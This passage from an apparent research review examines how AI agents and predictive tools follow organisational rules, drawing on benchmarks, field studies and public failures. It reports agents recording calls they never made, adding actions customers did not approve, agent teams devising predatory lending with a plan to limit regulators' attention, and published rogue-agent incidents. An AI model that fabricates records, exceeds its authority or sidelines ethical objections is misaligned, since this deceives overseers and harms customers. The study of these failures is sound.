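After 60 such cases, the team can be 95 percent confident that this chance is below about 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, the mix of cases stays the same and staff report their failures. The last assumption may be the weakest. Orr's technicians told their stories to colleagues, but O-I-B-A-R can turn a story into a dated record that someone might bring up at an appraisal. If staff stop reporting failures, the list of exceptions will look complete when it isn't.

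The method also depends on somebody noticing a failure. For example, a customer of nineteen years who gets a refusal letter without a phone call may move to another bank without saying why. None of the four gaps covers an agent that had the rule, the exception and the facts, but still put finishing the job first.

### When the tool has the rules

Benchmarks can avoid the problem of unwritten rules by giving the model a written policy and checking whether it complies. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with policies for eight invented organisations. A carmaker's chatbot, for example, could discuss published safety ratings but could not mention competitors. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 handled 97 percent or more of the straightforward permitted requests correctly. They correctly refused only 13 to 40 percent of the plainly prohibited requests, and 3 to 20 percent of those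 whose purpose was disguised. The scoring was strict, and a chatbot failed even if its substantive answer to a prohibited request was harmless.

Newer models do much better when one rule applies at a time, but not when several apply at once. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 companies with a total of 882 rules. In one case, a chatbot was allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asked about lunch options. A good answer would describe the food without giving medical advice. Five models made errors in 2.4 to 4.2 percent of cases when each rule came up separately, and in 15.9 to 49.3 percent when the same rules applied together. The length of the request did not explain the increase. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate for combined rules.

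Most of the nine models in the full test did worst on rules that set a condition, such as asking for something before releasing information. They often had the answer but gave it too early. At the bank, an agent might tell a caller an account balance and then ask for proof of identity.

Liu and colleagues designed the questions to expose conflicts between rules, so these error rates apply to difficult requests. When an LLM wrote test questions from the policies without guidance towards such conflicts, the error rate for two models was 4 percent, compared with 32 percent for the full method. But requests that involve several rules are common. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations labelled by people, 47.6 percent involved more than one policy. The LLM that graded the answers also missed about 30 percent of the errors that people found, so the true rates may be higher.

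Liu and colleagues found low error rates for single rules, which seems inconsistent with the poor refusal rates in *COMPASS*. Better models and different scoring may each explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues checked what an answer should include and avoid, and did not always require a refusal.

Rules are harder to apply when they have exceptions, even written ones. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to check other chatbots' conversations and list every rule the chatbots had broken. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, produced exactly the right list in 54.0 percent of cases when the rules were independent. Its score fell to 35.3 percent when some rules waived or tightened others, and to 12.9 percent when the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text. Many real companies have private vocabularies that newcomers have to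 learn, although their policies do not use fictional terms.

An exact match is a demanding standard. The policies contained about 20 rules on average, and a checker that was right 97 percent of the time on each rule would get all 20 right in only 54 percent of cases. Still, a bank that wants one LLM to check another's work against the credit manual should test it on cases with exceptions, because accuracy on simple rules will overstate how well it performs.

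### Getting the right result by the wrong route

Agents carry out whole tasks, so they have more opportunities to break a rule. The best-known test is tau-bench, launched in 2024 by Sierra, which builds customer service agents. An LLM plays a customer of an airline, shop or phone company, and the agent has to solve the customer's problem with software tools while following a written policy. In the later version, tau2-bench, some requests violate the policy and the agent has to refuse them. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct final state and meets some requirements on what it tells the customer.

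Leading models now routinely pass more than 80 percent of these tasks. However, *J-tau* (2026) found that the benchmark still includes tasks that nobody can solve or that lack a single correct answer, and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) introduced a harder test, set in an invented financial company with 698 internal documents. A typical task needs information from about 19 of them. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. Even when Sierra gave it the right documents, it passed only about 40 percent, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later raised the best first-attempt score to 37.4 percent. By December, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score, 51.3 percent, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test. The two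 sets of results may not be strictly comparable, but progress has clearly been quick.

Some of the failures came from models doing too much. Sierra found that many took the correct actions and then added others without the customer's permission, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. The customer might welcome the extra action at first, but it could lead the bank to block a payment.

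A single success does not show that a model can do a task reliably. Sierra also measures how often a model passes the same task in four out of four attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so on 20.6 percent of tasks. If its chance of passing had been 37.4 percent on every task, it would have passed all four attempts on only about 2 percent of them. It must therefore be reliable on some tasks and fail almost every time on others. An organisation can find out which by repeating its tests.

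The same arithmetic applies within a single job. If an agent follows policy in 98 percent of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes 30 steps without a breach is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

Out of 1,000 loan applications, about 455 would contain at least one breach. To keep 95 percent of applications free of breaches, the agent would have to follow policy in 99.83 percent of steps. In practice errors may cluster, for example because one badly worded rule causes most of them. More applications would then be free of breaches at the same average error rate, and correcting that rule would prevent most of the errors.

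Checking only that the final database is correct can miss a breach of procedure. Suppose a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment, and the bank requires written confirmation. US rules oblige the bank to tell the customer this during the call and to give the address where the confirmation must be sent. An AI agent that omits this step can still record the dispute correctly, but the customer may never send the confirmation.

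*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) grades results and procedures separately. It contains 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and 53 rules derived from US regulations. Software checked matters such as the order of events, and an LLM judged wording, such as whether the agent had made misleading promises. Seven models produced 840 runs. The agent got the right result in 69.3 percent of the runs, but it got the right result and followed the required procedure in only 13.8 percent, so about four in five apparent successes breached the procedure.

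A run failed if the agent missed a single requirement, however minor. Senior software engineers reviewed the rules, and Yu and colleagues do not treat a failed check as proof that an agent broke the law. The agents also worked from policy instructions while the LLM judge used a separate checklist, so some agents may have broken rules they were never clearly given. Even so, the difference between 69 and 14 percent is a good reason for a bank to read a sample of its agent's conversations as well as check the records the agent leaves behind.

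### Weighing facts as the organisation does

Many norms concern how much weight to give each fact. Two lenders may look at the same facts and follow the same law, but one may give the most weight to the applicant's savings and the other to steady employment. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) tested whether LLMs weigh facts the way particular organisations have.

They fitted the same kind of statistical model to an organisation's past decisions and to an LLM's decisions on the same cases. Each fit gives a list of weights, β, one for every fact. They then compared the two lists:

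$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{LLM}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{LLM}}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the weights in the two lists are in the same proportions, 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a bank gives savings a weight of 3 and employment a weight of 1, while an LLM gives savings 1 and employment 3. The score is then (3×1 + 1×3) ÷ (√10 × √10), or 0.6.

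Weller and Barkett used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial to test how closely ten models weighed facts as the court did. Scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted its score. Models with higher scores also agreed with the court's verdicts more often. When Weller and Barkett told the models which facts had mattered most in the court's past decisions, the score of the lowest-scoring model, GPT-5.4-nano, rose to about 0.70. Stating an unwritten pattern can therefore help, at least where an institution has published its reasoning for decades.

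The other test used a well-known set of German credit records. Five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06 and were about as accurate as a coin toss. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points. A bank that compared the models on accuracy alone would be unlikely to notice that DeepSeek-v3.2 rejected almost all applicants.

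Weller and Barkett warn that a model which perfectly matched the historical pattern in the credit records might be reproducing discrimination. That pattern gave as much weight to an applicant's sex and marital status as to property, and nearly as much to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. When Weller and Barkett described the pattern to the models, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial facts, such as the state of the applicant's current account, but not to sex and marital status. Four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status.

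This selective response suggests that the models learned in training not to use such facts. But they were so inaccurate that they may just have been bad at the task. The dataset labels each applicant a good or bad risk, and Weller and Barkett treat the label as the lender's decision. If the labels instead record how the loans turned out, the models failed to match the factors that predicted repayment rather than a lender's policy.

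Past decisions can be used to teach a tool the norms that a manual leaves out, but they also include habits that nobody would defend in writing. Before a bank uses ten years of loan files to show an LLM how its loan officers think, someone has to decide which of the officers' habits the LLM should learn.

### Norms that get lost in a team

Organisations increasingly divide work among several AI agents, as they do among employees. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a team of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent using the same model. They set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical standards. Ten required consultancy proposals for situations that had led real companies into trouble with US regulators. The other two required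 software, including a system to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, an LLM scored ethics against Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For the sepsis system, the ethics measure was the share of cases it missed.

In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues describe a task in which a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It added a compliance plan to minimise regulators' attention.

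The agents' conversations suggest how this happened. A managing agent divided up the work, and any ethical limit it left out of a sub-task tended to disappear. An agent that projected revenue, for example, did not consider who would pay the interest. Some agents raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped including them. In a software task, an agent that had built a fairly balanced news ranking approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Many of these agents had never received the norm that applied to their part of the job, but those that excluded the objectors seem to have put the task first.

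Refusals explain only some of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78 percent of the gap in the consultancy tasks remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human crowdworkers also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, though their ratings reflect ordinary opinion rather than expertise in law or ethics.

The effect depends heavily on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap almost vanished in the sepsis task but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. All these models predate the current ones. An organisation that plans to use a team of agents therefore has to test that team, because results from a single agent or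 an older team don't establish how it will behave.

### Failing the task before breaking the rule

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it.

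The requirement is meant for cases like the agent that logs phone calls it never made. Under the code, the agent would have to report that it could not clear the backlog by Friday, and its manager could then act on that. The requirement does not help when the model never received a rule, or when it misreads one and completes the task believing that it complied.

It could also make accepted exceptions harder to grant. Suppose the credit manual requires two years of accounts and the bakery lost its records in a fire. An experienced officer might accept tax returns and a letter from the accountant. A model that has only the manual could classify this as working around a rule and fail the application. The baker would then have to wait until someone took up the case.

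Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model's priorities. In the default setting of *CXBench*, the agent can prepare a request but cannot submit it. Separate software submits the request only if it matches the details the customer has confirmed. Yu and colleagues used this control to guarantee the order of these steps, but it could not ensure that the agent gave the required notices or avoided misleading promises. A bank could likewise block every refusal to a customer of more than ten years until its phone system shows a call of at least two minutes. That would stop an agent from inventing calls, but an officer would still have to make the conversation worthwhile.

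## What field studies show of tools in daily use

Tests on invented companies can measure how often a tool breaks a rule, but they leave out the employee who must act on its output. Field studies can reveal workarounds that staff are unlikely to mention in a survey, who is held responsible for a bad output, and how habits change over several years. They cannot measure how common a failure is, because they cover only a few organisations. Most of the tools described below are predictive models that predate the use of LLMs at work, so newer tools may not share their faults.

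### Marks on a mammogram

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on three studies of breast cancer care from about 20 years of observing people at work in healthcare. In the UK screening programme it describes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The first records a recommendation and a short comment, such as "new", and the second adds a final comment. One final comment read "BT I think, HRT related", which would mean little to a patient but was enough for colleagues with the same training.

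In the early 2000s, developers built a prototype to replace the first radiologist. It marked suspicious areas on the image but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply them. One looked at a row of marks and decided they were all on harmless features. Another dismissed a mark near the edge of the film as a flaw in the image, because the software had made that mistake before.

Radiologists gradually built up what Procter and colleagues call a "biography" of the system, a remembered pattern of its behaviour. This helped them, but it was not based on knowledge of how the software worked. A radiologist who has learned to ignore marks near the edge could also ignore a tumour there.

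The prototype did not improve results in real-world use, and no clinic adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of reasons given for its marks. It also produced many false marks, which alone might have been enough to make it fail.

The researchers give three reasons why even a more accurate tool would have to explain itself. The first is that accuracy varies between types of tumour, between clinics and over time, though a hospital could deal with that through regular testing, without any explanations. The other two are harder to answer. Radiologists have to keep showing colleagues that their judgement can be trusted, and they need the tool's reasons to account for any decision that draws on it. At the meetings where hospital staff plan a patient's treatment, the radiologist and the pathologist each present their findings, and colleagues can question them. A radiologist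 who can only report that the computer marked something cannot answer those questions, however accurate the computer is.

Procter and colleagues suggest that, instead of relying on memory of how the tool has behaved, clinicians use a searchable record of its past cases, including what clinicians decided and what the patient turned out to have. A radiologist puzzled by a mark could look up similar cases, and finding none would be a warning.

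### Accurate tools that disappointed a hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well on standard measures of accuracy, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

The problem was that the developers had trained the tools on labels from qualified experts, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and tested them by counting how often they agreed with such labels. A label records an expert's conclusion but not the know-how behind it, such as what the expert does when a scan is unclear. A tool can therefore match the labels almost perfectly and still repeat the labellers' mistakes. Hospitals can partly avoid this by testing tools against firmer evidence than expert opinion, such as biopsy results, where it exists.

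In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), the same researchers then studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital. The departments used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first impressions and gave no reasons. In two departments, the radiologists set the results aside. In the lung cancer department, they went back to the CT scan to look for what might have led to the tool's result, and they regularly used the results in their final decisions. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) say this habit made radiologists better informed and treatment more accurate.

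None of the three departments had explanations, so the lack of them does not alone determine whether professionals use a tool. It also matters whether they can check a result themselves and are willing to spend time doing so, which reduces any savings the hospital hoped for. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews earlier research and finds that experts tend either to rely too heavily on opaque tools or to refuse them, but the lung radiologists did neither. Both hospital studies predate current models, so they are better evidence of how professionals handle a puzzling result than of how often they get one today.

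### What developers and staff taught each other

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed how three AI projects unfolded from 15 interviews with 11 people between 2019 and 2022. In each project, developers and staff had to learn about each other's work before the tool was useful.

A state revenue office in Australasia wanted to predict which owners would fall behind on their land tax. Its supplier trained a model on seven years of records about nearly 100,000 taxpayers. Call-centre staff saw a colour from green to red, with the reasons for it. The supplier's developers explained to staff that a 90 percent chance of default was not certain enough to send letters automatically.

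The model combined a neural network with a random forest, a large set of decision trees. The developers could show which inputs mattered in the forest, but not in the network. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues present the combination as a way to get both accuracy and explanations. However, reasons taken from only one part of the model may not accurately explain the combined score, and the staff who read them out to taxpayers could not tell whether they did.

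The project also used a prediction to guess at causes. Some people under 35 kept missing payments despite many letters, and the agency had no record of contacting them digitally. It concluded that they might be willing to pay but had moved house. It switched this age group to email, and more of them paid on time. The paper does not compare them with similar taxpayers who still got letters, so the emails may not explain all of the improvement. The agency could have tested this by first switching a randomly chosen half of the group.

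A hospital built a tool to warn emergency department nurses about waiting patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurses had been using simple cut-offs, counting a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis but not a pulse of 119. The developers showed them that the real pattern was more complicated.

Before the tool went into everyday use, when problems are easiest to fix, the developers also learned that nurses were too busy to walk round the waiting area and look for changes in patients. Official procedure required these rounds, and the team had planned the tool on the assumption that nurses did them.

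The safety department of a large US-based company vets the written safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year. The compliance manager, who had written the criteria, took a blind test against an early version of an AI tool and was alarmed to find mistakes in the human judgements. The finished tool highlights the few words in a document that led to its verdict, so a reviewer can compare them with the original. Reviewers can overrule the verdict, and the developers retrain the model on their corrections. Human judgements can also be wrong, as the blind test showed, so the company has good reason to check those corrections first.

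Most of the 11 people interviewed for the study had designed, built or managed the tools, and none were triage nurses or call-centre workers. The claim that staff came to understand the tools therefore rests largely on accounts from the people who explained them. All three organisations also had a say in how their tool was built. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that a company buying a ready-made chatbot may have little influence over what it explains.

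### Defending decisions made by software

*Let Me Explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports the most detailed observations. Each researcher spent years following a different group of experts. A predictive model had taken over a decision these experts used to make, but they still had to present the results to clients and could not easily overrule the model.

| Site | What the software decided | What experts told clients at first | What changed |
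|---|---|---|---|
| German bank, 2019 to 2025, about 31 days of observation | Whether to grant a loan, and on what terms | Reasons of their own, with the software's reasons hidden | Very little |
| Biotechnology company, 2021 to 2023, about 170 days | Which seeds were good enough to sell | Familiar defects, such as colour | They learned to interpret the software's images |
| Consumer goods company, 2018 to 2022, about 180 days | Which job applicants to interview | The software's scores and graphs, with little comment | They redesigned the report with the developers |

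Loan consultants at one bank could once approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. From 2017, they entered the customer's data and the software decided. If it refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often puzzled the consultants. One consultant could not see why a customer with an above-average income and no debts was described as having an "unstable financial situation".

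Consultants did not show customers the page and instead offered explanations from experience. One found it convenient to blame inflation or currency markets for new income thresholds, and asked, "How should the customer know?" Another insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, although the customer knew of no unpaid debts. These explanations were not faithful to the software's decision, and they were also poor justifications because nobody had checked whether they were true of the customer. Someone who believed the credit-history explanation could waste months trying to repair a record that had no bad entries.

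Besides wanting to save face, the consultants feared that customers would apply online if they knew how little a consultant now decided, and that the bank would then cut consultants' jobs. Few customers challenged the explanations they were given. Some accepted them politely but planned to try another bank, so the consultants never learned that their explanations had failed. A count of complaints would also have missed the problem. By 2025, managers were worried that customers no longer saw any value in visiting a branch.

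At a seed company, sorters used to judge quality by eye and hand. The new machines used X-rays and other images, and rejected seeds for reasons the sorters could not follow. When supply chain managers asked why seeds were rejected, the sorters blamed colour or size, even if the model had used other criteria.

The managers soon complained, because "colour" did not help them decide which country should get a batch. The sorters began to study the images and ran small projects to compare what they saw with how the seeds grew. They could then point to part of an image and warn that some plants might come up late. In weekly meetings with the managers, they learned what each buyer cared about.

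The sorters mainly learned how the images related to plants. That may differ from what made the model reject a particular seed, but it was what the managers needed. Managers also used the sorters' evidence to turn down buyers' complaints, sometimes refusing a refund because, they said, the buyer had mishandled the seed. The study does not establish whether those buyers were to blame.

Senior managers had never thought much of their recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters welcomed software that seemed objective. It scored applicants' personalities using statistical links between traits and employees' performance. The managers were impressed until they tried to use the scores, when one asked whether a 59 was good or bad.

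The recruiters and developers spent four months working on a new report. It compared each applicant with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions about weak traits. Managers began telling applicants that AI had given them a low score for openness to experience and asking them to respond. The recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions, but they presented the report as the software's work, so anyone who wanted to dispute it would not have known to contact them.

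Mayer and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to whether clients thought the experts knew something they did not, and whether the two sides met often enough for the experts to learn what clients needed. Their explanation fits all three cases, but so do others. The bank's clients were outsiders who could leave, while clients in the other two cases were the experts' colleagues. Sorters could also examine a seed and watch it grow, whereas a consultant cannot see what a refused customer would have repaid.

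The study also measures whether clients accepted decisions, which is different from whether the decisions were right. The managers' enthusiasm for the new report is not evidence that the software picked good employees. An organisation that judges explanations by how persuasive they are could reward the wrong ones.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a predictive model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and analysed it in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. It used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year. Some had to show bank statements,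 and others were visited at home by investigators, who reportedly counted toothbrushes.

In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) drew on public documents to reconstruct how the city used the model, after the city turned down their request for an interview. In 2019 the model's scores led to 22 percent of fraud investigations, although the model never officially left its pilot stage.

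**What officials could explain.** The city's data scientists could rank the inputs by importance. Age came first, and missed appointments were in the top five. This ranking describes the model in general but doesn't explain why officials chose a particular person. When Buszydlik and colleagues tried a counterfactual method on the model, some results required changing as many as 70 inputs, which nobody could do in practice. Checking how the inputs worked together would also have been hard, because 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs.

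Rotterdam did not tell recipients that a model had selected them, so they could hardly ask for an explanation. In *gekleurde technologie* (2021), the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, also found no way to trace the choices officials had made on ethical questions. Braun and colleagues needed nearly two years to gather their material, and got the training data only because the city had left it in a file by mistake. The public did not get a full account of how the model worked until six years after its launch, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

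The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, which was taken as the probability that they were cheating or had cheated. But the city had trained the model only on people it had already investigated, and staff had picked some of them on their own judgement or after a tip. Suppose staff investigated young mothers only after a tip but chose older men at random. Young mothers would look riskier in the records even if both groups broke the rules equally often.

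The city would have needed to investigate a random sample of recipients and train the model on those cases. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article in the trade publication Gemeente.nu, suggests that the city should have used data on all recipients. That would not have been enough, because the city has no result for anyone it never investigated.

Even a sound score would have been a poor measure of dishonesty. Small errors could cost people part of their benefits, and someone who has money troubles and speaks little Dutch may be more likely to fill in a form wrongly. According to a Gemeente Rotterdam document, re-examinations were also meant to find out whether people needed support. Officials treated a high score as a reason for suspicion, though they could have used it to offer help.

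The city's own evaluation also found that the model was only 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. If random checks had found fraud in 20 out of 100 cases, checks guided by the model would have found it in 30, and the other 70 people would have been investigated needlessly.

Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, one in which everybody was a man and one in which everybody was a woman, and compared the risk scores. They did the same with other characteristics. Being female, young or a parent raised a person's score, as did speaking poor Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination based on origin to select people as high risk because of their language.

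The journalists had no figures on how much fraud investigators found in each group. Those figures would show whether the scores were more accurate for some groups than for others. Whether a city may investigate people for speaking poor Dutch is a question about norms, which neither those figures nor a better prediction would answer.

Rotterdam knew its model might pick too many people of one gender, age, district or relationship status, and its code included a test for this. The city confirmed that nobody had used the test, which the internal handbook did not mention. Buszydlik and colleagues note that the auditors also found that nobody had been clearly assigned responsibility for the system as a whole. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the investigation, that it had never audited its own model for bias.

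The city also breached EU data protection law by not informing recipients. Buszydlik and colleagues cite three articles of that law that require organisations to be open with the people whose data they use. These conclusions come from auditors, researchers and journalists, not a court.

Staff were supposed to filter the model's suggestions before anyone opened an investigation, but biased selections still got through, and some people were investigated repeatedly while the model was in use. It is unclear whether the officers who carried out the re-examinations knew how the city had chosen the people they were examining. This matters because an officer who assumes that a colleague had grounds for suspicion will interpret the same bank statement differently.

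Buszydlik and colleagues identified five hazards in the system and judged that explanation software, even if it worked perfectly, could reduce only two: staff misreading the model's output, and recipients struggling to complain about it. The software could not repair bad data, make the city tell people about the model, or stop the model from selecting the same people repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that their list of hazards depends on how they drew the system's boundaries. The city could limit repeated selection without any AI research, by adopting a rule against re-examining people whom investigators had recently cleared.

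The city suspended the model in 2021 and accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. By then, people had already lost benefits over small errors. Gemeente.nu reports that a later audit was much less critical. The city adopted rules for algorithms in 2022 and has since revised them in response to the audits and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

### Failures on the public record

Court and company records also document failures, though usually in less detail than field studies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard that the airline's website chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer included a link to the page containing that policy.

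Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the customer, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case does not show why the chatbot misstated the policy. The customer could prove the error with a screenshot, whereas the German bank's customers were told their reasons in person and had no similar record.

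More recent failures involve agents. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases show that tools much newer than Rotterdam's can also go wrong in use. They can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many failures went unnoticed or unpublished. A company that uses agents can estimate its own rate by logging every task and having someone check a random sample, including tasks that appeared to go well.

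## How professionals decide when an AI advises them

An agent's task log can show how often the agent fails, but not whether the person working with it would have noticed. In experiments that tested this, professionals often struggled to tell good advice from bad, and explanations helped them little.

### When a person makes a good tool worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, but tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they offer little evidence about current LLMs.

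The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows, first alone and then with a tool's recommendation. Before the officer sees any recommendations, the two compare like this:

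| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right at first | 67 | 8 |
| Officer wrong at first | 18 | 7 |

The officer gets 75 right and the tool gets 85 right. They disagree on 26 applications, and only those can change the result. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, call it a positive consultation when someone corrects a wrong judgement by following right advice, and a negative consultation when someone gives up a right judgement for wrong advice. If the officer follows the tool in 12 of the 18 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 8 where it is wrong, the final number of right decisions is

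$$75+12-6=81$$

The tool has helped the officer, but the bank would have done better with the tool alone. By rejecting some of its advice, the officer avoided 2 of the tool's mistakes but kept 6 of their own. To make fewer mistakes than the tool, an officer has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This gets harder as tools improve, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more of the officer's objections will be wrong.

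The officer's overreliance in this example is 6 out of 8, or 75 percent. Simpler measures can mislead. The officer followed the tool in 18 of the 26 disagreements, but that figure includes both good and bad decisions. The officer's final decisions matched 13 of the tool's 15 wrong recommendations, but in 7 of those cases the officer had already made the same mistake. Measuring overreliance properly therefore requires a known right answer and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice.

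### Explanations on a recruiting screen

A good explanation might help people decide which recommendations to reject. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) studied 410 HR managers in Germany to test whether explanations at least help people understand what is on the screen.

Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt part of a dashboard that a software company advertises for ranking job applicants. The candidate in first place had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why. Every manager saw this version first. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each manager a second version that added either the features that mattered most, a "what if" statement about changes that would affect the result, or the general ranking criteria.

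The managers rated both versions on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. They also answered yes, no or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about each, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills. All three additions raised the ratings modestly but mostly did not improve understanding. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low or medium scored between about 2.5 and 3 out of 5 with or without the list of important features. Random answers would have scored about 1.7.

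Managers with high self-rated knowledge improved from 1.98 to 3.35 when they got the list. But their first score was barely better than guessing and well below that of similar managers in the other groups, who had seen the same screen. Kalff and Simbeck point out this oddity, and part of the gain may just be a return to normal after an unusually low first score. Managers with low self-rated knowledge did worse with the "what if" statements, dropping from 2.93 to 2.36. The study compared nine combinations of knowledge and explanation, though, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

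All the managers saw the screen without explanations first, so practice or boredom could also have affected the second score. They did not choose anyone for a job, so the experiment measured understanding rather than overreliance. The managers liked the explanations but mostly understood no more than before, which shows why a company should not judge explanations by asking users whether they like them.

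### Trust and responsibility

In an online experiment, Matschak and colleagues measured the decisions of 200 people who classified prices with the help of an AI whose advice was sometimes wrong. Some participants also saw which features had contributed to each recommendation.

Greater transparency had two opposing effects on negative consultations, in which people accept bad advice. It directly reduced them, but people who found the tool more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on positive consultations, so the extra trust led people to accept more bad advice without clearly helping them to accept good advice.

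The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than it may look, because the researchers controlled who saw an explanation but not who trusted the tool. Tiredness, for example, might make people both trust the tool more and check its advice less, even if trust itself had no effect on checking. An experiment could address this by deciding at random whether each participant is told that the tool has a good or a poor record. The stakes may also matter, since people who classify prices online have less reason to check than an officer who has to face the customer.

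### More cancers found with less reading

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports one of the best results for people and AI working together. The randomised trial included about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. One radiologist read most mammograms in this group, and two read those with the highest scores.

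Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Interim results also showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate of these cancers matters because detecting more cancers at screening helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them.

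Earlier software sometimes made good radiologists worse. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the loan example, because skilled readers have more correct judgements that wrong advice could overturn.

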